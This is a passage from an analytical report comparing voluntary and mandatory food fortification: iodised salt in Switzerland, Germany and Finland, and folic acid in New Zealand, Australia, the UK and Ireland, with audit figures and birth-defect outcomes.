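New kinds of food make persuasion harder. *Contribution of plant-based dairy and fish alternatives to iodine nutrition* (Khalil and Herter-Aeberli, 2024) covers 477 substitutes for milk, yoghurt, cheese and fish on sale in Zurich. Four of them, all oat drinks from the same brand, contained added iodine. Three portions of dairy products a day supply about 25 percent of an adult's recommended iodine, while the same portions of unfortified substitutes supply 0.7 percent. A voluntary system can therefore lose coverage without any company breaking a promise, if people switch to products whose makers never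 took part.

In 2020–22, Fischer and colleagues measured a median urinary iodine concentration of 127 micrograms per litre in children aged 6 to 12, which is adequate and not significantly different from 2015. However, only six of the 414 schools they contacted took part, and even with paediatricians' help the sample reached about half its planned size. Pregnant women had a median of 97, down from 140 in 2015 and well below the 150 considered adequate for them. Some of this is due to dilute urine, since women who drink more have less iodine in each litre. About half of the pregnant women took an iodine supplement. After correcting for dilution, Fischer and colleagues estimated that 31 percent of those who took no supplement got too little iodine, compared with almost none of those who did.

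This shortage may do little harm. The researchers tested thyroid hormones in 383 pregnant women, and all but one had normal results. The SAMS commission also cites a randomised trial in which iodine supplements improved the iodine levels of mildly deficient pregnant women but showed no long-term benefit for their children's development. This is another reason to doubt the large IQ gains in the Danish model.

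Even so, some Swiss researchers now mention a mandate as an option. The commission noted in 2018 that Swiss children and women had median iodine levels only half those in populations with mandatory iodisation. *Cross sectional study on the prevalence and associated factors of iodine status*, a study of Lausanne residents, doubts that adding more iodine to salt again would be enough, partly because doctors want people to eat less salt. It suggests a mandate for processed foods as a possible alternative, though this might require new legislation.

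### Germany

Iodised salt is also voluntary in Germany, but there is no state salt company to make it the standard product. In a representative survey of 1,001 people aged 14 and over, 76 percent still said that they used it at home, according to *Einsatz von jodiertem Speisesalz bei Brot und Wurst* (2024), a report by the regional consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Thüringen. Household use matters less than this figure suggests, because most of the salt that Germans eat comes from processed food.

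The best evidence on processed food in Germany is a 2018 University of Giessen survey, *Repräsentative Markterhebung zur Verwendung von Jodsalz in handwerklich und industriell gefertigten Lebensmitteln*. It covered 30,345 products, about two thirds of which contained added salt. Just under 30 percent of the salted products contained iodised salt, and the share was falling. Both large manufacturers and small craft businesses often ignored the government's slogan, "if salt, then iodised salt". Among organic substitutes for meat and sausage, the share was only 3.4 percent in 2024, according to *Ergänzende Auswertungen JOD 2024* by the Max Rubner-Institut, the federal food research institute.

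Around 2000, experts thought Germany had largely overcome iodine deficiency, but it has since returned. *Produktmonitoring Jodsalz* (2023) reports that about 30 percent of adults and 44 percent of children get less iodine than the estimated average requirement. The farming newspaper LW heute reports that Germans now get, on average, only about two thirds of the recommended amount, and that an important reason is the falling use of iodised salt in processed food.

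The German and Swiss figures for processed food are close, at just under 30 and 34 percent. But only 5.4 percent of Swiss children were short of iodine by Fischer and colleagues' estimate, compared with 44 percent of German children. The studies may have used different cut-offs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The dose may explain some of it, since German salt contains 15 to 25 milligrams of iodine per kilogram and Swiss salt contains 25. Bread probably matters too, because most Swiss bakeries use iodised salt and Swiss people eat a lot of bread. Counting products gives a frozen snack the same weight as a daily loaf, so two countries with similar counts can differ widely in how much iodine people eat.

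The decline has several possible causes, and it is unclear how much each contributes. The consumer organisation calls iodised salt an easy way for the food industry to improve iodine intake, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rules on iodine levels differ between European countries, which may give companies that sell across borders a reason to use plain salt. Organic brands use less iodised salt, as they do in Switzerland. No single company is responsible for the result, and a sausage maker that stops using iodised salt makes only a tiny difference to the country's iodine supply.

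Germany's official policy still relies on information. The federal agriculture ministry's "if salt, then iodised salt" campaign tells people to use iodised salt and choose foods made with it, according to *Sachstand Jod* (2026), a paper from the dairy industry association MIV. The campaign mostly addresses shoppers, but manufacturers choose the salt in most food. The federal institutes for food research and for risk assessment want food makers to use more iodised salt. In 2023, after studies had found falling iodine levels in children's urine, the ministry also had the food research institute start checking the labels of ready-made foods. Germany therefore now measures its coverage regularly, which is a first step under either a voluntary or a mandatory policy.

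### Finland's two agreements with industry

Finland shows that a voluntary scheme can also work without a state monopoly. Iodised salt had been on sale there since 1949, but few people bought it, and in some areas 30 to 40 percent of schoolchildren had goitres in 1953–54. In the late 1950s the firms that packed and imported the country's salt agreed with the State Commission of Nutrition to import only salt containing 25 micrograms of potassium iodide per gram (about 19 micrograms of iodine). Three quarters of households used iodised salt by 1969 and 95 percent by 1979, according to Nyström and colleagues.

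In Finland, a small group of firms controlled salt imports, and once they had agreed to supply iodised salt, households got iodine without having to choose it. Denmark's 1998 programme instead depended on every bakery and sausage factory that bought salt choosing the iodised kind. Finnish farmers also began using iodised feed in the same period as the agreement, and the iodine content of milk rose from 30 micrograms per litre in 1950 to 180 in the 1970s. By the 1980s Finns had the highest iodine intake in Europe, about two thirds of it from milk, other dairy products and eggs. Goitre had almost disappeared among schoolchildren by 1965–66, but it is impossible to say how much of the decline was due to salt and how much to milk.

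Finland's success did not last either. In 1986 some experts considered iodised salt unnecessary because milk supplied so much iodine. Finns later drank less milk and bought less iodised salt, and by the 2010s the population was mildly deficient. In 2015 the National Nutrition Council, after working with ministries and the food industry's federation, issued a new recommendation. Several food and catering companies soon announced that they would switch to iodised salt.

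Finland used a similar approach for vitamin D, which people at northern latitudes lack in winter because the skin needs sunlight to make it. From 2003 producers added it to liquid milk and to spreads such as margarine, and in 2010 the authorities doubled the recommended amounts. Fortification was voluntary, but almost all producers took part. As with salt, a few companies mattered most, above all Valio, a farmer-owned dairy group that handles most of the country's milk.

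Finland's national health surveys measured vitamin D in the blood of thousands of adults before and after fortification. The average rose from 48 nanomoles per litre in 2000 to 65 in 2011, passing the common threshold of 50 for an adequate level. But the share of adults taking vitamin D pills rose from 11 to 41 percent over the same years, so fortified food was not the only cause. Among people who took no pills, levels rose by 20 nanomoles per litre in those who drank milk every day and by 14 in those who did not. The difference of 6 is the clearest evidence of the effect of fortified milk. It probably understates the effect of the whole programme, because people who avoid milk may still eat fortified spreads.

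## Folic acid in New Zealand and Australia

Denmark gave up on voluntary iodisation after 18 months, but New Zealand left folic acid fortification to bakers for nearly 14 years after its mandate was due to start in 2009. Australia, which had agreed to the same plan, introduced its mandate on time. The two countries share a food standards code, and since the mid-1990s both had advised women to take folic acid tablets and allowed manufacturers to fortify foods such as breakfast cereals. This makes them easier to compare than most pairs of countries. New Zealand's bakers were also audited often enough to show how far they kept their promise to fortify.

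### New Zealand puts off its mandate

In 2007 both governments agreed to require folic acid in bread from September 2009. Australia required flour millers to add it, while New Zealand required bakers to do so. New Zealand chose bakers because fortifying flour might have hurt its few millers' trade with other countries, according to *The Health Benefits and Risks of Folic Acid Fortification of Food* (2018), a joint review by the Royal Society Te Apārangi (the national academy of sciences) and the office of the prime minister's chief science advisor.

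New Zealand then changed government. At an industry summit in 2009, bakers unanimously backed voluntary fortification of more breads aimed at women of childbearing age, as NutraIngredients' *New Zealand bakers agree to voluntary folic acid fortification* reported. The president of their association also said the industry would support a campaign to tell women about folic acid. Kate Wilkinson, the food safety minister, deferred the mandate to May 2012.

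Wilkinson wanted to use the delay to study voluntary fortification and to learn from Australia's mandate, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry's *Folic Acid Fortification* (2012). But she made her decision in August 2012 without Australia's health results, which Australia did not expect until 2013 or 2014 and which came out in 2016.

Wilkinson (2012), in *Bread fortifying with folic acid to be voluntary*, said 88 of 134 public submissions had favoured a voluntary scheme and the clear message was "people want choice". The new standard allowed bakers to add up to 250 micrograms of folic acid per 100 grams of bread but did not require them to. The government hoped bakers would eventually fortify up to half of all packaged bread.

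She also said that the share of women whose low blood folate put a pregnancy at risk had nearly halved between 2008 and 2011, but this probably did not happen. In a national survey in 2008/09, 26 percent of women had enough folate, compared with 59 percent in a 2011 survey, but the 2011 sample had more well-off women and fewer Māori and Pacific women. When researchers later retested some of the 2008/09 samples with the method used in a 2014/15 national survey, they found no significant change between the two national surveys. In 2014/15 only 16 percent of women of childbearing age had enough folate to minimise the risk of a defect.

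### The case against a mandate

Bakers objected to the cost of new equipment, recipes, packaging and staff training, and to the ongoing cost of fortifying bread. They also expected to lose sales in a shrinking market, but neither the government's survey nor published research supported this fear. In 2017, only 2 to 3 percent of people said they avoided products containing folic acid, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Voluntary Folic Acid Fortification Monitoring and Evaluation Report* (2018).

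Dosing was difficult because a baker has to spread an amount as small as 200 micrograms of folic acid evenly through every 100 grams of bread. In 2011, researchers tested the 17 best-selling fortified breads against that target. The median was 144 micrograms per 100 grams, and a quarter of the results were 41 or less.

The NZ Food & Grocery Council, the food manufacturers' lobby, made the wider argument in *FGC welcomes folic acid decision* that a mandate would expose the whole population to extra folic acid to reach a small number of women. The council and the Baking Industry Research Trust had commissioned a report from two professors, David Smith of Oxford and Helga Refsum of Oslo, who estimated that fortification might prevent up to six affected pregnancies a year. They thought folic acid had probably already reduced the rate of defects about as far as it could, and warned of possible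 harm to small groups who would consume too much.

Six was a reasonable estimate at the time. The joint regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand, had reached the same figure in 2006, but a government model in 2012 put it at 17. The claim that the rate could hardly fall further was much weaker, because most women still had too little folate. John Forman, of the New Zealand Organisation for Rare Disorders, said up to 20 babies a year would die or be seriously disabled because of the decision. He also complained, as Chibber reported in *Voluntary bread folate policy hailed by industry*, that in three years the bakers had fortified only 12.5 percent of their products and had not delivered the awareness campaign.

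Most adults agreed with the bakers that fortification should be optional. In 2011, 54 percent wanted it optional and 29 percent wanted it compulsory. By 2017 the figures were 56 and 23 percent, and among women of childbearing age they were 61 and 19 percent. People said that they should be able to choose and that only a small group would benefit.

In a 2011 survey of women who had recently given birth, only 5 percent had deliberately chosen fortified bread around the time they conceived. Among those who knew why bakers added folic acid, the figure was 8 percent. Many of the women who most needed folic acid tablets also did not take them. Only 21 percent of recently pregnant women aged 16 to 24 said they had taken folic acid before their latest pregnancy, compared with 63 percent of those aged 35 to 44.

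New Zealand has required bakers to use iodised salt in most bread since September 2009, the same month its folic acid mandate was supposed to begin. Few people objected to the iodine requirement. The Chief Science Advisor's office and the Royal Society suggest that this was partly because the whole population was short of iodine and stood to benefit. The change was probably also easier for bakers, who already put salt in their bread and only had to buy a different kind.

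### Is folic acid safe for everyone else?

The most serious objection was that a mandate might harm people who would gain nothing from it. In 2017 the Ministry of Health asked for a scientific review, and an expert panel spent much of its time on cancer. Cells need folate to divide, so extra folic acid might speed the growth of an existing tumour.

Clinical trials and studies that followed large groups of people found no consistent effect on cancer, but most of the trials were too short to detect cancers that take decades to appear. Genetic studies can cover a whole lifetime because some people inherit a version of the MTHFR gene that leaves them with less folate in their blood. People inherit it by chance, so comparing those with and without it works somewhat like a randomised trial. These studies suggest that higher folate may be linked to more prostate and bowel cancer, but less breast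 cancer and less cancer overall.

The panel called this evidence limited, partly because the genetic studies do not test fortification itself. It unanimously concluded that the benefits of mandatory fortification of packaged bread outweighed any potential harm, but acknowledged that weighing the two involves value judgements. The benefit goes to children and their families, while any extra prostate cancer would affect older men.

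Another worry concerned older people who lack vitamin B12, a deficiency that causes anaemia and can damage the nerves. Folic acid can treat the anaemia and so hide the deficiency while the nerve damage continues. To guard against this, the US Institute of Medicine set an upper limit for adults in 1998. It reviewed B12-deficient patients who had taken high doses of folic acid, found that nerve problems almost always appeared above 5,000 micrograms a day, and divided that figure by five to get a limit of 1,000.

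Wald and colleagues later argued that this limit has no scientific basis. The Institute had not accounted for how many patients received each dose. When Wald and colleagues did, higher doses were no longer associated with more nerve damage, which suggests that the lack of B12 caused the damage. Even if the limit is right, few adults would exceed it. *Folic acid fortification* (Gibbs, Doonan and van der Logt, 2019), a technical paper for the New Zealand government, estimated that under 1 percent would do so under any of the options, not counting supplements.

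Children are more likely than adults to exceed their limits for folic acid. The experts derived the children's limits from the adult limit by adjusting for body weight, because they had no evidence of harm in children. The limit is 300 micrograms a day for ages 1 to 3 and 400 for ages 4 to 8. After Australia's mandate, the share of children above the limit rose from 5 to 21 percent at ages 2 to 3 and from 3 to 15 percent at ages 4 to 8. Gibbs and colleagues do not consider small excesses a risk, because the limits include a wide safety margin.

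The limits on children's folic acid intake still affected the policy. Gibbs and colleagues estimated that fortifying all wheat flour would prevent 8 to 14 affected pregnancies a year, compared with 5 to 8 for fortifying only bread-making flour. But it would also put up to 36 percent of children aged 5 to 8 over their limit, compared with at most 6 percent, so they recommended the narrower options. If Wald and colleagues are right that the limit has no good basis, New Zealand could have prevented several more defects a year by fortifying all wheat flour.

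The 6 percent may also be too low, since Australia's very similar rule put 15 percent of a similar age group over the limit. New Zealand had last surveyed children's diets in 2002 and adults' in 2008/09. An industry group, the NZ Food & Grocery Council, also complained about this, warning in *Folic acid fortification* that without newer data the government risked "flying blind".

### What the bakers delivered

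The New Zealand Association of Bakers and the supermarkets' own-label suppliers adopted a code of practice in 2014. Signatories promised to fortify at least 25 percent of their packaged sliced bread by the end of that year, and to work towards 50 percent. The target dose was 200 micrograms per 100 grams of bread. There was no legal penalty for missing either target, but the Baking Industry Research Trust audited the bread every year.

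Fortified bread made up 12.5 percent of production in 2011 and 14 percent of signatories' packaged sliced bread in 2012. The share was only about 19 percent in 2014, so the bakers missed their deadline, but it rose to 32 percent in 2015 and 38 percent in 2016. The code, with its targets, deadline and yearly audits, seems to have achieved more than the threat of a mandate, since the bakers did little while they faced that threat between 2009 and 2012. But the share was still 38 percent in 2017, and it never reached 50 percent. New Zealand Food Safety put it at about 40 percent in August 2023.

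They also added less folic acid than they had promised. The 2017 audit found a median of 164 micrograms per 100 grams. The delivered share, which is coverage multiplied by the ratio of the actual to the promised dose, was therefore

0.38 × (164 / 200) = 0.31

People therefore received about 31 percent of the folic acid they would have received if the signatories had fortified all their packaged sliced bread at the full dose. A year earlier, coverage was the same but the figure was 36 percent, because the median dose was higher, at 191 micrograms.

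Even 31 percent may be too high. The signatories make about 90 percent of New Zealand's packaged bread, so their fortified loaves were only 34 percent of the total. The government also tested bread in 2016 and found a median of 130 micrograms, well below the industry's figure of 191 for the same year. The Ministry for Primary Industries warns against comparing the two surveys directly because they covered different brands and sampled them differently. The table shows the delivered share under each assumption.

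| Coverage | Dose from the 2017 industry audit (164) | Dose from the 2016 government survey (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories' packaged bread (38%) | 31% | 25% |
| All packaged bread (34%) | 28% | 22% |

These figures are approximate, partly because they use a median where the formula calls for an average. By every estimate, the public got less than a third of the folic acid that full fortification would have delivered. Most of the shortfall came from low coverage, but the bakers' own code required only 25 percent. By 2017 they had comfortably exceeded that minimum, though at a lower dose than they had agreed to.

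The code may have worked least well for the women who most needed it. Officials could not tell whether it had reduced defects, because live births with a defect had been declining since 2000, long before the code, and the numbers are small and vary widely from year to year. Affected pregnancies ranged from 49 to 81 a year between 2011 and 2015.

### Australia's results

Australia has required 200 to 300 micrograms of folic acid per 100 grams of bread-making flour since September 2009. The mean folic acid intake of women aged 16 to 44 rose from 102 to 247 micrograms a day. Officials had predicted that the mandate would reduce neural tube defects by 4 to 16 percent.

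Hilder (2016) carried out the official evaluation, *Neural Tube Defects in Australia, 2007–2011*. She collected records of 1,030 affected babies, including those from terminated pregnancies. She compared babies conceived between October 2006 and December 2008 with babies conceived between October 2009 and March 2011. She left out the nine months in between, while millers phased in the change. The rates below are per 10,000 conceptions that ended in a birth.

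| Mothers | Before the mandate | After the mandate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.2 | 8.7 | −14% |
| Indigenous | 19.6 | 5.1 | −74% |
| Non-Indigenous | 9.3 | 8.5 | −9% |

Defects also fell by 55 percent among the babies of teenagers. They rose by 19 percent among the babies of women aged 35 or over, though this could be due to chance.

The overall fall could have been close to zero, since its margin of error runs from 0.7 to 26.2 percent. New South Wales recorded only about half as many defects per birth as the states with nearly complete records. The percentage change is still right if New South Wales missed the same share of defects before and after the mandate, but when Hilder left the state out, the fall was 12.5 percent and no longer statistically significant. Victoria's births are missing because its register was not up to date. Defects had also been falling since the mid-1990s,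 and Hilder could not separate that trend from the effect of the mandate. She had only 18 months of conceptions after the mandate began, and she says her study does not prove that fortification caused the fall.

Other official bodies were less careful. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Monitoring the health impacts of mandatory folic acid and iodine fortification 2016* (2016) says that mandatory fortification "resulted in" fewer defects. New Zealand's government makes the same claim on its website.

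The fall among Indigenous women is much stronger evidence. There were few cases, but even the low end of the margin of error is a fall of 45 percent. The existing trend cannot easily explain it either, because the rate for Indigenous women had stayed about the same during earlier health campaigns, while defects had become less common among the babies of non-Indigenous women. The rate fell most in the group that tablets, advice and voluntary fortification had helped least, as would be expected if the mandate worked.

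New Zealand's officials also argued, less convincingly, that their country's rate of defects, 10.6 per 10,000 births in 2011–15, was higher than Australia's 8.7. But the Australian figure includes the undercount in New South Wales. Without that state, Australia's rate after the mandate was 11.2, slightly higher than New Zealand's. Differences in counting could easily explain the gap in either direction. The comparison of national rates therefore adds little to the case for a mandate in New Zealand, which depends on women's blood folate and the changes within Australia.

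### How many defects could New Zealand have prevented?

Gibbs and colleagues estimated that a mandate from 2009 would have prevented 134 to 180 affected pregnancies over ten years. They estimated that a new mandate would prevent only 5 to 9 a year, or at most 90 over ten years. The estimates differ because the researchers compared the mandate with different starting points.

The estimates come from three models. Each simulates 60,000 pregnancies, estimates how much extra folic acid would raise the women's blood folate, and calculates the resulting risk of a defect. For October 2009 to 2015, the baseline is women's blood folate in 2008/09, when very little bread contained folic acid. The models estimate that a mandate would have prevented 102, 155 and 148 affected pregnancies in that period, or about 17 to 26 a year. For 2015 to 2019, the baseline is the voluntary scheme, which by then covered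 about a third of packaged bread. The estimates for that period are 32, 25 and 21, or about 5 to 8 a year. Together, the two periods give the totals of 134, 180 and 169. The estimate for a new mandate also counts only the gain beyond what voluntary fortification already achieved.

By this calculation, the voluntary scheme achieved half to three quarters of what a mandate could, although it delivered less than a third of the folic acid. This is possible in principle, because the first few micrograms have the largest effect in women with little folate. But the estimate for the early years is probably too high, because it doesn't count the bread that bakers fortified before 2015. The models may also count some folic acid twice. Women's blood in 2008/09 already reflected the folic acid in breakfast cereals, and the intake figures that Gibbs and colleagues added to the blood measurements seem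 to include cereals again.

Australia's experience also suggests a lower figure. New Zealand had about 64 affected pregnancies a year in 2011–15, so preventing 17 to 26 would have meant a fall of roughly 27 to 40 percent. A fall of 14 percent, like Australia's, would have prevented about 9 a year, or 90 over the decade, which is still a lot of harm from the delay.

### From the bakery to the flour mill

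The panel's 2018 review and a public consultation in 2019 led the government to reconsider a mandate. In July 2021 it announced one, which it expected to prevent between 162 and 240 defects over 30 years, according to Rare Disorders NZ (2021). This is 5 to 8 a year, close to the industry's own experts' 2012 estimate. The government now thought that number justified a mandate, and the new evidence from Australia and on safety made the decision easier.

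The mandate began in August 2023, after a two-year transition. It applies to all non-organic wheat flour for making bread, so millers must now add the folic acid, as they do in Australia. In the modelling, fortifying flour and fortifying bread prevented almost the same number of defects, but fortifying flour was more practical. A few millers can add folic acid for the whole country, whereas each bakery would otherwise have to dose its own dough, which the audits had shown to be hard. Fortifying flour also adds folic acid to bread that the code did not cover, such as flatbreads and loaves from small bakeries.

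By then the industry had stopped opposing a mandate. Katherine Rich, head of the Food & Grocery Council, had welcomed the voluntary decision in 2012. In 2021 she said that the council would help its members meet the deadline and that full coverage would be easier to reach by fortifying flour than batches of bread, as FMCG Business reported. Requiring millers instead of bakers to add the folic acid had removed one of the bakers' main objections, although this option had been avoided in 2007 because millers were worried about exports.

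The mandate also leaves people some choice, because organic bread, bread made from other grains, and flour for cakes, biscuits, pastry and pizza are exempt. Bakers' voluntary code no longer applies, a change that World Grain's *New Zealand requires folic acid fortification for flour* explained in advance.

New Zealand does not yet have results showing whether the mandate is working. In 2026 the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Mandatory fortification of flour with folic acid* still cited Australia's falls in defects and gave none for New Zealand. *Food Group Consumption and Nutrient Intake by Breastfeeding Women*, published in 2025, found that 42 percent of the New Zealand women it covered got too little folate even with supplements, but suggested that intake may have improved since the mandate. Two of the women exceeded the upper limit for folic acid, so the study also recommended blood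 tests to monitor both problems.

Counts of defects will take much longer to show an effect. In 2019 the latest complete figures were for 2015, and a fall of 5 to 8 cases a year would be hard to see when the total can change by 20 or more from one year to the next. Blood tests could show an effect sooner, as they did in Australia within a year of its mandate.

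## Folic acid in the United Kingdom and Ireland

New Zealand's mandate started 14 years late, and the United Kingdom has taken even longer. In 1991, British researchers published the trial that settled the main scientific question, but the law requiring millers to add folic acid to flour does not take effect until 13 December 2026. Ireland's government accepted a mandate in 2006, then shelved it because food companies seemed to be solving the problem by fortifying foods voluntarily. The companies later stopped adding folic acid to most of those foods.

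### The 1991 trial

Before 1991, doctors had noticed that women who took vitamins around conception had fewer babies with neural tube defects, but those women may have been healthier in other ways. Britain's Medical Research Council tested whether the vitamins themselves prevented the defects in a trial at 33 centres in seven countries. All 1,817 women in the trial had already had an affected pregnancy, which greatly raises the risk of another. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to folic acid, a mixture of other vitamins, both or neither, to separate the effect of folic acid from that of the other vitamins. The folic acid dose was 4 milligrams a day, ten times what governments now advise for most women.

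Among the 1,195 pregnancies with known outcomes, there were 6 neural tube defects in the half of the women who took folic acid and 21 in the half who did not, a reduction of 72 percent. With so few cases, the true reduction could have been anywhere from 29 to 88 percent. The other vitamins made no clear difference. The organisers stopped the trial early because they could no longer justify withholding folic acid. A pooled analysis of four trials, including this one, found a similar effect, with women who took folic acid having about 31 percent of the risk of those who did not, according to *Folate and global health umbrella review series, part 1*.

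### Why tablets and breakfast cereals were not enough

After the trial, the British government advised women to take folic acid tablets and let manufacturers fortify foods such as breakfast cereals. Many women took the tablets too late or not at all. In England, the share who took folic acid before pregnancy fell from 26 percent in 2020/21 to below 20 percent in 2024/25, according to *Falling Use of Preconception Folic Acid Supplements and Neural Tube Defect Prevention* (Schoenaker, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026). Another 69 percent started once they knew they were pregnant, when the neural tube has usually closed and folic acid can no longer prevent a defect.

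Better publicity can have only a limited effect, because about half of British pregnancies are unplanned. Use of folic acid tablets also differs sharply by ethnicity and income. Use in London has always been above the national average and is still rising, while it has fallen in other regions.

Fortified cereals help women who have not planned a pregnancy, but only if they happen to eat them. Ireland had the same mix of advice and voluntary fortification, and the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Update Report on Folic Acid and the Prevention of Birth Defects* (2016) found that about 36 percent of women of childbearing age there had enough folate in their blood for the best protection against birth defects. Among the one in five young women who ate no fortified food and took no supplements, the share was only 16 percent.

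Across Europe, the prevalence of neural tube defects did not fall between 1990 and 2011, although governments promoted supplements throughout. Better detection may have hidden a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

### Fifteen years from recommendation to decision

In 2006 the Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition, which advises the British government, recommended fortifying flour with folic acid. The Food Standards Agency agreed, but the chief medical officer then encouraged the agency to consider more studies on cancer and heart disease, as British Baker reported in 2009. New Zealand's panel later examined the same concern about cancer. The British committee repeated its recommendation in 2009 and 2017.

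The UK government held a public consultation in 2019 and decided in September 2021 to require fortification. It took three more years to pass the regulations and gave millers another two to comply, partly because ministers were also reviewing the other rules on bread and flour after Britain left the European Union. They co-ordinated the two changes to limit the burden on industry, according to the government's *Summary of responses and government response*.

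Officials expect the mandate to prevent about 200 affected pregnancies a year. At that rate, a mandate would have prevented about 3,000 in the 15 years between the recommendation and the decision. This rough estimate depends entirely on the official forecast, which may be optimistic.

### What the British law requires

*The Bread and Flour (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2024* (2024) require millers to add 0.25 milligrams of folic acid to every 100 grams of flour made from common wheat. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have passed their own versions. The law exempts wholemeal flour and small mills, meaning those that can make no more than 500 tonnes a year and have made less than that in each of the last three years. It does not cover flour from other kinds of wheat, such as spelt and durum, or from other grains.

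Local councils enforce the rule. An officer who has good reason to think that a miller is breaking it can serve an improvement notice, which explains what is wrong and gives the miller at least 14 days to fix it. The miller can appeal to a tribunal. Ignoring the notice is an offence that carries a fine, but breaking the rule is no longer an offence in itself, as it was under the old regulations. The Welsh government says, in an explanation published by the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that notices are more proportionate and avoid the high cost of going to court. A miller who adds too little folic acid pays no fine if the problem is fixed on time, so the law's effect will depend heavily on how often councils test flour.

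The Food Standards Agency expects the mandate to reduce neural tube defects by about 20 percent. The reduction in the 1991 trial was much larger, but so was the dose. To get the recommended 400 micrograms a day from flour alone, a woman would have to eat about 230 grams of it, or roughly nine slices of white bread. This allows for a 30 percent loss in baking, the upper figure in the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Report of the Implementation Group on Folic Acid Food Fortification* (2009). After Australia introduced a similar dose, neural tube defects fell by 14 percent, with a margin of error that includes 20 percent. The British rule also covers flour for cakes and biscuits, while Australia's covers only flour for bread.

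An estimated 29 percent of women eat very little bread, according to the British Nutrition Foundation's *Public consultation on proposed mandatory fortification of flour with folic acid*. Food Ingredients First's *New UK legislation mandates fortifying flour with folic acid to protect newborns* reported that Neena Modi, a professor of neonatal medicine at Imperial College London, objected that the law leaves out women who eat rice or wholemeal bread or cannot eat gluten. Schoenaker and colleagues share this concern and add that some women may stop taking folic acid tablets because they think flour now gives them enough. The chief medical officers raised the same risk in November 2024 and asked health professionals to keep recommending supplements.

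Millers have accepted the change with little resistance. Their trade association, UK Flour Millers, calls fortification with folic acid safe and effective. Its members were used to compulsory additions, because the government had required calcium in flour since the Second World War and iron and two B vitamins since the 1950s. Most mills could add folic acid using a process they already ran. By contrast, New Zealand's millers argued in the 2000s that the cost of equipping their mills and monitoring the dose would put them out of business, according to the Flour Fortification Initiative's *Roadblocks to Progress*.

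British industry complained mainly about labels. Every product that contains the flour has to list folic acid as an ingredient, so biscuit and ready-meal makers also have to reprint their packaging. The transition gave them two years, and products that were on the market or already labelled before 13 December can stay on sale. The agency expected some products to contain the new flour from autumn 2025. Some millers told customers about the change in advance, for example Cotswold Flour in *Introduction of Folic Acid Fortification in Non‑Wholemeal Wheat Flours*.

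Some smaller bakers disliked the policy. The Real Bread Campaign, run by the food and farming alliance Sustain, calls the compulsory additions "token nutrients". The campaign welcomed the exemptions for small mills and for other kinds of wheat.

### Ireland shelves its mandate

Ireland had more reason than most countries to act. In the early 1980s about 3.5 of every 1,000 births there had a neural tube defect. Almost half of Irish people carry gene variants that affect how the body uses folate, and these may account for up to a quarter of the cases. Abortion was also illegal, so a much larger share of affected babies were born alive, 81 percent of reported cases in Dublin compared with 11 percent in Paris.

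The rate had fallen to about 1 per 1,000 by the mid-1990s. A national committee nonetheless recommended in July 2006 that most bread contain 120 micrograms of folic acid per 100 grams, on top of what companies were already adding to other foods. The health minister accepted the recommendation and set up a group to carry it out.

The group first measured the starting point so that it could later tell whether the mandate had worked. It counted defects in all 21 Irish maternity units for 2005 and 2006 and found 116 among 125,279 births, or 0.93 per 1,000. It tested about 1,500 blood samples and found that over half of women aged 16 to 40 had enough folate for the best protection. It also found more than 200 fortified foods on sale, including milk, yoghurt, soup and fruit juice, and estimated that about 25 percent of bread contained added folic acid.

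These results persuaded the group to recommend putting the mandate on hold. It cited the fall in the defect rate, folic acid intake about 30 percent higher than two or three years earlier, and new laboratory studies suggesting a link between high doses and cancer. Ireland announced the decision in March 2009. Even the Dublin research team that later documented the decline in fortified foods thought at the time that a mandate was probably unnecessary, according to NutraIngredients' *No need for Irish folic acid fortification, say researchers* (2009).

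There were already reasons to doubt that voluntary fortification was enough. The group's report called its defect count the first accurate national figure, so there was no reliable earlier figure for comparison. *Folic Acid Food Fortification* points out that other countries had reached defect rates of 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000, which left room for improvement. Tests of Irish bread found that many loaves contained 23 to 224 percent more folic acid than the label stated, while a few labelled as fortified contained none.

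Companies had also made no promise to continue, and could change the dose or stop without telling anyone. Voluntary fortification in Ireland had increased noticeably from 2003, when the European Union began discussing rules on health claims, according to *Empowering people to be healthier*. The timing suggests that marketing was part of the motive. The group wanted tighter controls on voluntary fortification, but Ireland had nothing like the target, deadline and yearly audit that New Zealand's bakers later accepted.

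### What happened to the fortified foods

Researchers at Dublin City University checked food labels in Irish supermarkets in 2004, 2008 and 2013–14. Their paper, *Folic acid levels in some food staples in Ireland* (2015), reported a major decline in the number of fortified staples by 2014, and later audits found that the decline had continued. McMenemy and Sweeney's *An exploratory study of the level of folic acid in food staples* (2022) covered the leading supermarkets between 2017 and 2021. It found no folic acid in any milk or spread, or in any bread except some gluten-free loaves. Several breakfast cereals still contained it, mostly ones aimed at children.

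| | Figures behind the 2009 decision | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bread with added folic acid | About 25% (2006–07) | None, except some gluten-free (2017–21) |
| Women with enough folate for the best protection | Over 50% (2006) | 36% (2008–10) |
| Neural tube defects per 1,000 births | 0.93 (2005–06) | 1.17 (2011) |

The evidence is clearest for bread. The earlier figure is an estimate for the whole market and the later one comes from labels in large shops, but this difference in method cannot explain a drop from a quarter to almost nothing. *Cork doctor*, an August 2026 article by Conlon, still lists spreads and some milks among fortified foods, so the audits may have missed a few fortified products, or a few may have come back since.

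The blood results behind the 36 percent come from a national survey conducted between 2008 and 2010, around the time of the decision and before much of the decline. The two surveys sampled different women, so the earlier one may have been too optimistic. In that case, Ireland shelved its mandate when only about a third of women were well protected, and many of them probably lost some of that protection afterwards.

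It is uncertain whether the decline caused more defects. The Irish Examiner's *Birth defects up after fall in folic-acid fortified food* linked the two, reporting a rise from 0.92 per 1,000 births in 2009 to 1.17 in 2011. But Ireland has only about 80 cases a year, so the rise is fewer than 20 extra cases and could be due to chance. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland said only that the rate "may have increased". It could not be more definite because Ireland still lacked the full register of affected pregnancies that the group had recommended in its 2009 report.

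The group's measurements were useful, but they covered the market at a single moment, when companies were adding more folic acid than before. The government treated that level as if it would last. According to *Folic Acid Food Fortification*, the decision could be reconsidered as evidence emerged on possible harms from folic acid. The government could also have agreed to reconsider if voluntary fortification fell, for example if the share of fortified bread dropped below 20 percent. Officials would then have had a reason to return to the mandate by 2014 at the latest.

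### Irish policy in 2026

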